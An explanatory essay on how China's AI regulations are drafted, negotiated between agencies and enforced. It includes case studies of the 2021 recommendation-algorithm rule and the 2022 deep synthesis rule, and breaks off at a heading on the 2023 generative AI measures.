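# How Chinese AI safety rules are drafted, bargained over and enforced

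## Who writes AI rules in China, and three explanations of how they do it

China has regulated artificial intelligence since 2021 through a series of binding rules, each aimed at one kind of technology. The first dealt with the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see in news, video and shopping apps. Later rules covered deepfakes, then chatbots and other generative AI, then the labelling of AI-generated content. China's is the only regime compared in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) that has legislated for each generation of the technology as it arrived. A general AI law has been on the government's legislative plan since 2023 but has not passed.

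Officials present these as safety rules, but the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A central aim of the binding rules is to control online information, alongside protecting workers, consumers and people whose likeness appears in a deepfake. Severe AI risks, meaning large-scale harms such as loss of human control or help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, have so far appeared mainly in guidance and voluntary pledges.

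Sheehan (2023) argues in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that the requirements in China's AI rules change what companies build. Foreign commentators often dismiss the rules, arguing that the Communist Party can disregard them whenever it likes, a view that Sheehan says overlooks these requirements. The dispute began to matter more in practice in 2026, when China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI incidents, because the value of any such agreement depends on how Chinese agencies get companies to carry out decisions made in Beijing.

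### The agencies and their powers

The Party leadership stands above every agency that drafts AI rules. In December 2020, its Central Committee listed recommendation algorithms and deepfakes among many social and legal problems to address by 2025. Xi Jinping, the Party leader, had called in 2018 for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan finds little sign that Xi did more than set a direction. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they have not done so for the AI rules, and the texts lack the uncompromising line that marks his personal interventions. Sheehan made that judgement in July 2023, and it may be out of date.

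The State Council, which is roughly China's cabinet, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, rank below the Party leadership. Neither was involved in the first AI rules, but an AI law would require both, since the State Council prepares the draft and the Congress passes it.

Most of the binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is both a Party and a government body. It oversees online content, data and algorithms, and *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) notes that its website carries news of its recurring "clear and bright" enforcement drives alongside the rules. Before drafting a rule, the CAC brings its concerns to the Central Committee. Once the Committee approves an issue for regulation, the CAC writes the text, often with help from scholars at think tanks that belong to other ministries. It then asks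 those ministries to sign the final version, which gives them a stake in the rule and adds their enforcement powers to its own.

Provincial CAC offices do much of the practical work. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company must in practice complete a filing (*beian*), in which it submits its algorithm or model to the CAC system. The provincial office is usually its first point of contact.

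The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry. It signed the 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms and the 2022 rule on deepfakes, and it does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* It also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose engineers and policy analysts have worked closely with the CAC. CAICT, in practice, leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an association of firms and institutes. MIIT can also take the lead on rules. In April 2026, it and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

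The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, runs the national programme for spreading AI through the economy and has much influence over computing power and data. Early on, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) played a prominent role, helping to shape the 2017 national AI plan and setting up an expert committee that issued ethical principles, but it signed neither the 2021 nor the 2022 rule. Since a reorganisation in March 2023 it has also served as the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, and its staff now compare it to the White House science office. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, signed both rules. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which handles competition and consumer protection, signed only the 2021 rule.

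Companies have no formal vote on the rules, but they can influence them. Tencent, for example, promoted the neutral-sounding term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it in the title of the 2022 rule. The Party also has a presence inside companies, because Chinese law requires private firms to keep a Party organisation. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), this lets the party-state see directly what the firms are developing.

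### How the instruments rank

Chinese AI policy is set out in laws, provisions, measures, standards, opinions and frameworks, and these names are a poor guide to legal force. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* separates the general laws, which supply the legal foundation, from the measures on particular technologies that the CAC and other agencies have based on them. Nearly all the AI-specific rules belong to the second group. They are departmental rules, which are issued by one or more ministries and are binding, but rank below the laws of the legislature and the regulations of the State Council.

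| Instrument | Issuer | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017 |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, below laws | Network data security regulations, in force since 2025 |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Binding, below both of the above | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
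| Mandatory national standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Binding | Standard on marking AI-generated content, 2025 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary on paper | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, 2025 |
| Guidance | Ministries, expert and technical committees | Not binding | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised 2025 |

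Departmental rules rank low in China's legal hierarchy. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use one to add to people's duties or reduce their rights unless a law or a State Council measure provides the basis. The AI rules therefore rely on statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law for their authority. Party documents are outside this hierarchy, but a Central Committee opinion can matter more to an official than a statute.

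Documents of low formal rank can also matter more in practice than their rank suggests. The recommended standard on generative AI, GB/T 45654-2025, contains quantitative thresholds and detailed specifications, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats as evidence that regulators are willing to set capability-based safety standards. A company may lawfully ignore a recommended standard, but it has little practical freedom to do so if officials judge its filing against that standard.

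### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes the drafting process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is real-world conditions, such as a new technology, a new business model or a shift in public mood. For the generative AI rules, it was ChatGPT. The second layer is Xi's priorities and Party ideology, which determine what counts as a problem and which solutions are ruled out. In the third, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, AI scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over solutions. In the fourth, the Party and state bureaucracies turn proposals into legal text while competing with each other for influence.

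Proposals move back and forth between these layers and pick up new concerns along the way. The rule on recommendation algorithms began as a response to the Party's worry that apps such as ByteDance's were taking over its power to set the news agenda. The final version also protected delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, because academics and journalists had documented their working conditions. Sheehan places most of the activity on AI rules in the last two layers, and suggests that the debate has been unusually open because the questions are technical and new, and no ministry has spent decades defending a position on them.

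The funnel shows clearly who takes part and when. It is less useful for explaining why some clauses survive and others disappear, or what happens after a rule is published. Political scientists and standards specialists have offered explanations for both.

### Bargaining between agencies

Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg proposed the theory of fragmented authoritarianism in 1988. Lieberthal restated it and described its limits in the introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992). According to the theory, authority below the very top of the Chinese system is fragmented. China gives each bureaucracy a rank and divides functions among them, so a decision often needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can give orders to the others. Lieberthal defines bargaining narrowly, as negotiation over resources among units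 that can each effectively veto the outcome.

The reforms of the 1980s fragmented authority further. Localities and agencies acquired money outside the central budget, which they could use to pursue their own preferences. Leaders also became less likely to purge or demote officials whose proposals had lost, so officials argued harder. But Lieberthal observes that even in the late 1980s, hardly anyone questioned the right of the top leaders to make whatever decision they saw fit.

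Lieberthal acknowledges that the theory rested on narrow evidence. Foreign scholars had done most of their interviews in the economic bureaucracies, one of six clusters into which he divides the Chinese state. Contributors to the 1992 volume who studied personnel, education and the military found far less bargaining. He concludes that bargaining requires, at a minimum, tangible resources at stake and policies loose enough to leave room in how they are implemented.

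This qualification matters for AI because the CAC's main job, controlling online content, belongs to the propaganda cluster, where ministries have little money to trade. Computing power, industrial support and the freedom to launch products belong to the economic cluster. The original theory therefore gives reason to expect hard bargaining over AI rules mainly where they affect industry. A content rule that passed without such bargaining would be little evidence against the theory.

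Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, kept the framework but added more participants. He argues that barriers to entry have fallen for "policy entrepreneurs", people who invest time, energy and reputation in changing a policy. He identifies three types: officials whose agencies are only marginally involved, journalists and editors, and members of non-governmental organisations. They succeed by reframing an issue so that new allies have a legitimate reason to join. In a dispute over a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan, opponents shifted the issue from developing the west to protecting cultural heritage, which allowed the cultural relics authorities to get involved. The reporting on delivery workers fits this pattern well. Tencent's renaming of deepfakes is also framing, though companies are not among Mertha's three types.

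Scholars dispute whether the theory still describes China under Xi. JFIR's *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021), an essay from a Japanese foreign policy institute, reports that some scholars think Xi's reforms expose the theory's limits, and that others want to replace it entirely. For AI rules, the theory still makes testable predictions. Bargaining should cause delay, and texts should soften as more ministries sign. The CAC took four months to get from public draft to final text on recommendation algorithms and ten months on deepfakes, which gives a rough benchmark for what counts as slow. A rule that the CAC finishes quickly and alone, or that becomes stricter after other ministries join, would be evidence against the theory.

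However, the softening of a rule is weak evidence of bargaining on its own, because companies may have lobbied for it or the leadership may have decided that it wants growth. The evidence is much stronger when the weakened clause covers an area handled by a ministry that signed on between the draft and the final version.

### Gaps in local implementation

Once the ministries agree on a rule, the provinces still have to carry it out. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) examines how local officials tell the policies they must carry out from those they can safely ignore. In the 1990s, village and township officials pressed people to pay taxes, accept cremation and practise birth control, but ignored central policies that forbade excessive levies and coercion. O'Brien and Li attribute this to how the Party manages its officials. Each level of government supervises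 the officials one level down and holds them to performance targets, which favour policies with results that superiors can count. Mao's successors had also ended mass campaigns, an older source of pressure from above.

Birney (2013) calls the resulting system a "rule of mandates". Local officials must pursue high-priority targets but have immense discretion over which laws to implement. When an official doesn't enforce a law, they may be putting a higher-priority target first or they may be corrupt, and an observer can't tell which without more information.

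Some scholars doubt that "gap" is the right word, because it implies that Beijing wants full compliance. In *How Authoritarian Rule Works*, O'Brien (2010) discusses the sociologist Xueguang Zhou's work on collusion between local officials and their immediate superiors, and concludes that the system depends on officials ignoring many instructions, since the centre issues more ambitious orders than anyone could fulfil. Periodic crackdowns, such as food safety sweeps, are meant to limit evasion rather than end it. O'Brien also raises the possibility, citing *State Capacity and Local Agent Control* (Edin, 2003), that superiors only want their priority assignments done and offer no incentive for the rest. Edin's study drew on some 150 interviews, mostly in richer coastal areas. A scholar interviewed in Current Digest of the Chinese Press (2026) goes further and treats selective enforcement as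 deliberate statecraft.

Most of this research concerns villages and townships, which differ from a provincial internet office dealing with a large AI company, but the incentives may be similar. If they are, enforcement should vary with local interests. A province that hopes to build an AI industry would be likely to treat its own companies more gently or process their filings faster. Officials would also be likely to enforce duties they can count, such as completed filings or visible labels, more reliably than duties that require judgement, such as whether a model is safe. If provinces with very different stakes in the industry were similarly strict, that would be evidence against this explanation.

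Beijing's response to a gap between a rule and its enforcement helps show whether the central government tolerates that gap. If the CAC learns of lax enforcement and corrects it, the province was departing from central wishes. If the CAC knows and does nothing for years, the written rule probably overstated what the central government wanted.

### Rule-making by standards bodies

Regulators who want safe chatbots must eventually specify how many test questions a chatbot has to pass, and few have the expertise to do so. Writing about Chinese standards in general, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that no government has the in-house capacity to write all the technical standards of a modern economy, so Beijing has to give companies a larger part if it wants standards that work. Meanwhile, the Party is tightening its control over the same companies. *China's approach to AI standardisation*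 (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), likewise finds that state bodies and leading enterprises advance AI standards together, and rejects the assumption that the government commands and firms obey.

Two legal studies extend the argument beyond standards. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, dispute the view that China's model is top-down and leaves little room for anyone but the state. Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, examine the protection of minors and the regulation of content, and conclude that the state, companies and social groups produce the norms jointly. These studies make a good case that companies take part in making the rules, which is a weaker claim than saying that companies decide them.

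The state runs the formal process for setting standards. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that the Standardization Administration of China approves projects and represents the country in the main international standards organisations, while technical committees of experts do the drafting. At least three of these committees work on AI. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the standards for generative AI services. SC42 mirrors the international AI standards committee and has its secretariat in an institute under MIIT. More than 400 people from government, industry and academia attended its meeting in December 2025, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. MIIT also has its own AI standards committee, and SESEC counted over 500 participants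 at its plenary a week later. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to an MIIT official cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), but that total covers the whole sector and does not separate out safety.

If this explanation is right, the binding rule will stay general, and the requirements applied in practice will be in technical documents written with industry. *Regulatory Markets* notes that standards bodies have translated the 2023 measures on generative AI into specific tests and benchmarks, which gives the explanation some early support. A fair test must establish which documents contain the numerical requirements, whether companies helped to write them, and whether officials use them when deciding on a filing. The explanation fails in any case where the binding rule already contains the detail or officials disregard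 the standard.

This explanation can also be true alongside the bargaining one. Three committees with different sponsors give the ministries another place to compete. The law firm HSF Kramer lists the June 2024 guidelines for a national system of AI standards under the names of MIIT, the CAC's Party office, the NDRC and the Standardization Administration. Ministries that have agreed on vague language in a departmental rule may keep arguing over it in the standard.

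### Central control as the main rival

All three explanations assume that the central government leaves much to others. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that this has become less true since 2022. Local governments had treated the 2017 AI plan as an invitation to compete for industry, and put AI's economic potential ahead of the central government's security concerns. Meanwhile, the United States cut off China's access to advanced chips. China had aimed to make 70% of its semiconductors domestically by 2025, but the estimated share in 2024 was about 30%. Beijing responded by tightening central coordination, and in July 2025 Xi publicly rebuked local officials for reckless investment in strategic industries.

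Bartley argues that China's system is only partly centralised. Decentralised habits persist where growth and markets dominate, but the Party asserts top-down control over technologies it considers strategically vital, including AI. His evidence covers chips, data centres and industrial policy, not safety rules. If his argument also applies to safety rules, those the leaders care about most should be drafted quickly, finalised without being softened, and enforced equally across provinces.

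A hybrid of this kind can fit almost any result unless one says beforehand what the leaders care about most. Political content is the safest candidate because it appears so consistently in the rules. But Lieberthal's own findings suggest there would be little bargaining over political content, so a fast and strict content rule fits both theories. To distinguish them, one needs cases where security and economic interests are both large, such as a general AI law or rules on the most capable models. In those cases, fragmented authoritarianism predicts a stalemate or a compromise, while central control predicts a decision.

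### What makes a commitment credible

The same questions matter for promises to other governments. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect the promiser to keep it, which depends on will, capacity and observability. Will means that the leadership wants the promised outcome enough to accept the drawbacks, including those that appear only after signing. Capacity means that some agency has the authority and skill to make ministries, provinces and companies comply. Observability means that outsiders can find out whether they complied.

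If ministries bargain as equals, an agency that signs an agreement abroad may be unable to bind the others at home. If provinces enforce selectively, even a promise that Beijing makes sincerely can go unenforced in some of them. Detailed technical standards could make compliance easier to observe, because outsiders could compare test results with a published threshold, provided they can see the results. Central control would make the government better able to carry out a promise, but whether it did so would depend on what a few leaders wanted at the time.

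China's most visible weakness in dealing with severe AI risks is currently a lack of capacity. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate risks from the most advanced models. It lists the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, MOST, the foreign, state security and public security ministries and the military among the bodies with a stake in AI talks with the United States. Washington has a similar problem. Its evaluation process, which began with an executive order in June 2026, is voluntary, and several agencies are competing to run it.

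## The recommendation algorithm and deepfake rules of 2021 and 2022

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) reconstructed how the CAC's first two binding AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, came about. Sheehan took distinctive phrases from the finished rules, searched state media for their earliest appearances, and talked to advisers who had worked on the drafts. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, has published the CAC's drafts of both rules in English, so readers can see what changed once other ministries joined.

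### Toutiao and the missing editor-in-chief

ByteDance launched Toutiao in 2012 as an app that builds a personal news feed for each user. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that the app's algorithms only matched people with what interested them. He rejected the idea that Toutiao should teach users values or needed an editor-in-chief. On 23 December the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily*, published an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

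In September 2017 the newspaper's website ran three more articles on consecutive days. The first said vulgar content was spreading because algorithms had replaced human editors. The second said algorithms trapped readers in an "information cocoon" where they never saw other views. The third attacked Toutiao over copyright and called on the government to improve its regulations.

Officials began to punish ByteDance before they had a rule on algorithms to apply. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing office summoned the managers of its news app, Toutiao, and two days later Toutiao replaced its default social news feed with one that promoted the Party's line. In April 2018 the CAC and the broadcasting regulator, the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), separately summoned Toutiao and the video app Kuaishou. The CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.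 The NRTA then permanently banned another ByteDance app, for sharing jokes. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised in public and promised to bring the company's algorithms closer to national values.

Two agencies with overlapping powers had punished the same company in different ways, which fits the theory of fragmented authoritarianism. But there is no sign that they bargained with each other, and they shared the Party's complaint. Sheehan argues that the complaint was about responsibility, because the Party had always been able to hold a person accountable for featuring a story, and Toutiao now used software to make that decision.

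The app and its competitors also had more ordinary problems, such as advertisements for dubious medical treatments. An employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that the team showed users more sexual content whenever monthly user numbers fell.

### Face swaps and the stopgap rules of 2019

Deepfakes became a public issue in China in February 2019, when an internet user called "Face Change Bro" put the face of one well-known actress onto another in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video spread quickly, and its maker withdrew it within two days and apologised. By April a subcommittee of the legislature had announced an amendment to the civil code that banned using digital fabrication to violate someone's rights over their likeness. It explained that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping.

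That August a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days and drew complaints about privacy risks. In November the CAC issued a rule on online audio and video, which the NRTA and the Ministry of Culture and Tourism also signed. It banned using deep learning to create fake news and required labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. Sheehan thinks the rule was probably a rushed response to Zao, and notes that its scope and labelling requirement were vague.

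A month later the CAC issued a broader rule on online content. Platforms had to use their recommendation systems to promote "positive" material and intervene manually in their lists of hot topics. The rule mentioned users' right to make choices without explaining what that meant in practice.

### The committee that the CAC commissioned

While it was issuing these stopgaps, the CAC also sought technical help. In early 2019 it asked the AIIA, the industry alliance led in practice by CAICT, to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT ran the committee with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It held workshops with academics, think tanks and the leading platform companies.

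The committee drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies would promise to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy" online culture. It also wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems in news and finance, and by 2020 the AIIA was offering a certificate based on this work for news systems. The committee asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes, and began to draft methods for testing the detectors.

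Most of what outsiders know about the committee comes from a slide deck that the AIIA posted in 2020. The pledge resembles parts of the 2021 rule, but this doesn't prove that the rule's drafters worked from it. Sheehan claims only that the committee gave the CAC a place to learn about the technology and try out possible rules. The committee also gave engineers from an MIIT think tank a role in both subjects more than two years before MIIT signed a binding rule on either.

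The evidence that standards bodies made these rules is therefore weak. Companies and technical experts helped early on, but the final rules contain no test scores or numerical thresholds for algorithms, and the AIIA's certificate did not give companies full legal protection.

### How delivery workers got into the algorithm rule

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food delivery riders, based on dozens of interviews and the work of Chinese labour sociologists. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled almost all of the market, and their algorithms assigned orders, set delivery times and determined pay. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes how riders sped and ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness, sometimes on routes the app had drawn against traffic.

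Within a month the article had more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo alone. Meituan responded by giving riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me let customers choose to wait five minutes longer. State media joined in the criticism. The timing helped, because the government was about to begin a broad crackdown on the country's largest technology companies. But police detained riders who tried to organise strikes.

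In July 2021 seven agencies, led by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the CAC, issued guidance on riders' rights. It told platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set riders' targets and to use a "moderate" one. A month later the CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms, which included an article on workers whose tasks are assigned by software.

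Advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the public anger had led to the provisions on workers. This is the most direct evidence of influence in the history of either rule. It shows that journalists and the public influenced the CAC, which monitors online discussion and is unusually sensitive to it, but it isn't evidence of bargaining between ministries.

The worker article was already in the August draft, as Article 17 of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), although Sheehan at one point lists it among the changes made between the draft and the final version. The final version added a mention of workers' rights to pay and rest. SAMR may still have influenced the article before the draft appeared, since it had just led the guidance on riders with the CAC.

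### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

Tencent had a commercial reason to worry about a rule on deepfakes, because its games, films and streaming services could all use AI-generated content. In May 2020 its in-house think tank argued in a report that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for the whole technology and gave it an undeserved stigma. It proposed the name "deep synthesis" instead and described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare. The think tank accepted that fraud and disinformation were real dangers, but advised governments not to rush to regulate.

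Sheehan found no use of "deep synthesis" in Chinese state media before this report. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for rules. Thirteen months later the CAC put "deep synthesis" in the title of its draft. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) reproduces the CAC's explanatory note in Chinese. The note uses "deepfakes" only where it cites the Central Committee's instruction.

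The CAC wrote in the same note that it had visited companies, research institutes and universities and held expert seminars. Tencent therefore had opportunities to press for its term, but no one has shown that it did. Sheehan acknowledges that the drafters may simply have picked up a term already spreading among policy experts.

The change of name may also have worked against Tencent. Officials had worried mainly about swapped faces, but the report covered much more, to show how useful the technology was. The CAC's definition was similarly broad and included written text, music, image repair and virtual scenes. Tencent wanted light regulation of deepfakes and ended up with regulation of nearly all generated content, though the CAC may have planned a broad rule anyway. The old word also survived in the press. Zhang (2022), in *Regulating tech use to curb 'deepfake' risks*, a comment in the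 state newspaper *China Daily*, introduced the technology as "deep synthesis, or so-called 'deepfake'".

### What changed between the drafts and the final texts

The CAC's legal bureau appears to have drafted both rules. According to Sheehan, the CAC may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single rule and ask some of them to write parts of it. The draft then goes to the CAC's other bureaus and the relevant ministries before the CAC publishes it for comment, and returns to the ministries after the public has commented. Comparing the published versions therefore reveals only the second round of talks between ministries, because the public draft already included anything they settled in the first.

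The CAC issued both drafts alone. It signed the final algorithm rule with MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and SAMR on 31 December 2021, and the final deep synthesis rule with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security on 25 November 2022. The final wording is in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) and AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

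| Rule and subject | CAC's draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms: supervision | CAC and its local offices | CAC coordinates; telecoms, police and market regulators supervise in their own fields |
| Algorithms: competition | Bans unfair competition and self-preferencing | Bans unfair competition, monopolistic conduct and obstruction of other services |
| Algorithms: workers | Protect their rights and interests | Same duty, with pay and rest named |
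| Algorithms: discriminatory user tags | Banned | Ban removed |
| Algorithms: variety and clear ranking rules | Required | Encouraged |
| Algorithms: fines | 5,000 to 30,000 yuan | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis: supervision | CAC and its local offices coordinate | Telecoms and police authorities added |
| Deep synthesis: prominent labels | On all listed types of service | Where content might confuse or mislead |
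| Deep synthesis: filing | All providers | Providers able to influence or mobilise the public, and their technical suppliers |
| Deep synthesis: fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of its own; other laws apply |

The three new signatories' clearest gain was jurisdiction. The final algorithm rule lets them all supervise companies, impose its fines and help interpret its text. In the draft, the CAC had kept enforcement for its own offices.

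SAMR also seems to have gained an article on monopolies. Sheehan thinks SAMR most likely asked for it, and calls this an example of bureaucratic bargaining. DigiChina's summary of the changes also links the article to SAMR's role. Both links are inferences from the article's subject and SAMR's addition as a signatory.

However, the draft already banned unfair competition and self-preferencing, where a platform favours its own products. The final text no longer mentions self-preferencing. It also replaces the rule's own fines for unfair competition with penalties under other laws, which would include the antitrust law that SAMR enforces. If SAMR bargained for anything, it may have cared more about who punishes companies, and under which law, than about having a ban.

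The evidence of police influence is weaker. Both final rules require companies to guard against telecoms and online fraud, which neither draft did. The deep synthesis rule also lists ways to check users' identities, including a state online verification service. These additions suit the Ministry of Public Security, but there is no direct evidence that it asked for them.

MIIT's gains beyond its share of supervision are even harder to identify. The deep synthesis rule became softer on labels, filing and fines after MIIT joined, but this is weak evidence of bargaining. One might expect a ministry that promotes the industry to favour these changes, but companies also had an obvious interest in them, and labels and filing fall within the CAC's own field.

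The NRTA and the Ministry of Culture and Tourism signed the 2019 rule on audio and video, and both joined the general guidance on algorithms that nine agencies issued in September 2021. Neither signed the 2021 or the 2022 rule. But in a less noticed change, the final deep synthesis rule added an article requiring companies in online publishing, culture and video to obey those two agencies' rules as well. This could be routine drafting, or it could be the result of the two agencies defending their jurisdiction. It is at least as suggestive as the article on monopolies.

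The official notices provide the only direct evidence of the ministries' role. The CAC adopted the algorithm rule on 16 November 2021, and the notice records the agreement of the other three agencies. Sidley's *China Regulations on the Indepth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) reproduces a similar notice for the deepfake rule, which the CAC adopted on 3 November 2022 with the approval of MIIT and the police ministry. Sheehan reports no case of a ministry refusing to sign until it got what it wanted, but most of the process was not public.

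The simplest predictions of the bargaining theory fit these two rules poorly. The rule with more signatories was finished in less than half the time the other took. The algorithm rule lost some duties, but its fines rose and its central political requirements barely changed. Platforms still had to spread "positive energy" and fill their front pages and trending lists with content that fits "mainstream value orientations". The drafts support a narrower version of the theory, in which ministries divide enforcement among themselves while the CAC keeps control of content.

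### What companies have done since

The algorithm rule took effect on 1 March 2022. It created the algorithm registry, which later became central to the control of chatbots, and gave users the right to switch off personalised recommendations. By mid-March, Douyin, Toutiao, WeChat, Taobao, Baidu and Weibo had all added a switch, according to Pandaily's *Some Chinese Apps Allow Users to Easily Close “Personalize Recommendations”*. Most apps put it deep in their settings. In *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, a comment in *China Daily*, Li (2022) took this as a sign that the companies were reluctant to give users control.

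Little is known about whether the switch does much good. A trial registered as *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* was planned for mid-2025 to test which kinds of information make people more willing to use the switch. The registry lists the trial as still in development. Good figures on how many people turn recommendations off, and on what they see afterwards, would be more useful than another list of apps that offer the switch.

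Delivery companies changed their software. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that adjusting the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its public filing that its system calculates four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. This is Meituan's own claim, and a longer estimate doesn't guarantee a rider better pay or fewer hours. Sheehan did not try to measure the effect on riders, but cited anecdotal evidence that their work remained gruelling and precarious.

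In November 2024 the four agencies that had signed the algorithm rule started a nationwide drive to enforce its main duties. TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate online platform algorithms* (2024) says the drive's targets included information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, harm to delivery workers and price discrimination against loyal customers. Semafor's *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* notes that the demands closely followed those of 2022. This repetition suggests that routine supervision had not secured compliance.

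The drive ran until 14 February 2025. Companies had to inspect themselves against a checklist, which the law firm Guantao describes in Cai, *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The checks included how platforms manage the tags they attach to users and whether their measures against addiction work. The authorities thus supplied some of the practical detail that the rule lacked, without waiting for a formal standard.

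Some companies then disclosed more. Douyin publicly explained its recommendation algorithm for the first time in April 2025, and Meituan promised to phase out deductions from riders' pay for late deliveries by the end of 2025, according to Wang's *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025). A few platforms lagged behind. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports that in August the internet regulator in Beijing ordered the large platforms it supervises to publish the basic principles and workings of their algorithms. Companies had already been legally required to do this for more than three years.

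Officials have enforced the content duties more strictly. In September 2025 the CAC announced penalties against five major platforms within two weeks over their trending lists. Caixin's *China’s Online Content Crackdown Hits ByteDance and Alibaba Units* (2025) reports that one of them was Toutiao, eight years after the *People's Daily* articles. The CAC penalised Weibo and Kuaishou for too much celebrity gossip and trivia. *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (Luo and Li, 2025) describes the sanctions as warnings, orders to correct the problem by a deadline, and action against the staff responsible.

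Weibo had already been moving its list in the direction officials wanted. Its chief executive said the top ten had 90% more topics hosted by media organisations in the second half of 2024 than in the first (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025, *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法*).

Workers' protections have depended more on promises. The algorithm rule sets no fine for breaking its article on workers and leaves punishment to other laws. In January 2026 the authorities issued a trial "negative list" of practices that delivery, ride-hailing, shopping and travel platforms should avoid. By May, 14 platforms had carried out 63 improvements and made 139 commitments, according to CAC figures in TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Officials can easily report those totals to their superiors, but the totals don't show whether riders earn more, work shorter hours or have fewer accidents.

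Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that when the CAC announced the results, it also promised further action on unfair allocation of orders and excessive penalties for late delivery. A few weeks earlier, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council had issued guidelines saying that platforms should consult trade unions and workers' representatives when they set pay and delivery times, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 27)* (2026). The highest offices in the system now supported action on an issue that a magazine had raised in 2020, which should make it harder for local officials to ignore.

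This record is consistent with officials enforcing some duties much more firmly than others, but it offers little evidence about differences between provinces, because most of it concerns national drives and regulators in Beijing. Central officials also seem to know about the shortfall and to keep trying to correct it. In December 2026 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* that some platforms still put traffic ahead of responsibility. The article, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (2026), also called for closer coordination between departments, including joint enforcement.

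## The 2023 generative AI measures, from draft to final text

The CAC finished its deepfake rule five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rule was broad, but Sheehan explains that officials soon judged it inadequate for chatbots because they had written it with doctored faces and voices in mind and it did not cover services that run offline. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft measures on generative AI. Three months later, the CAC and six other agencies jointly issued a final version that was much milder towards industry, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services.

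### Three months from draft to final text

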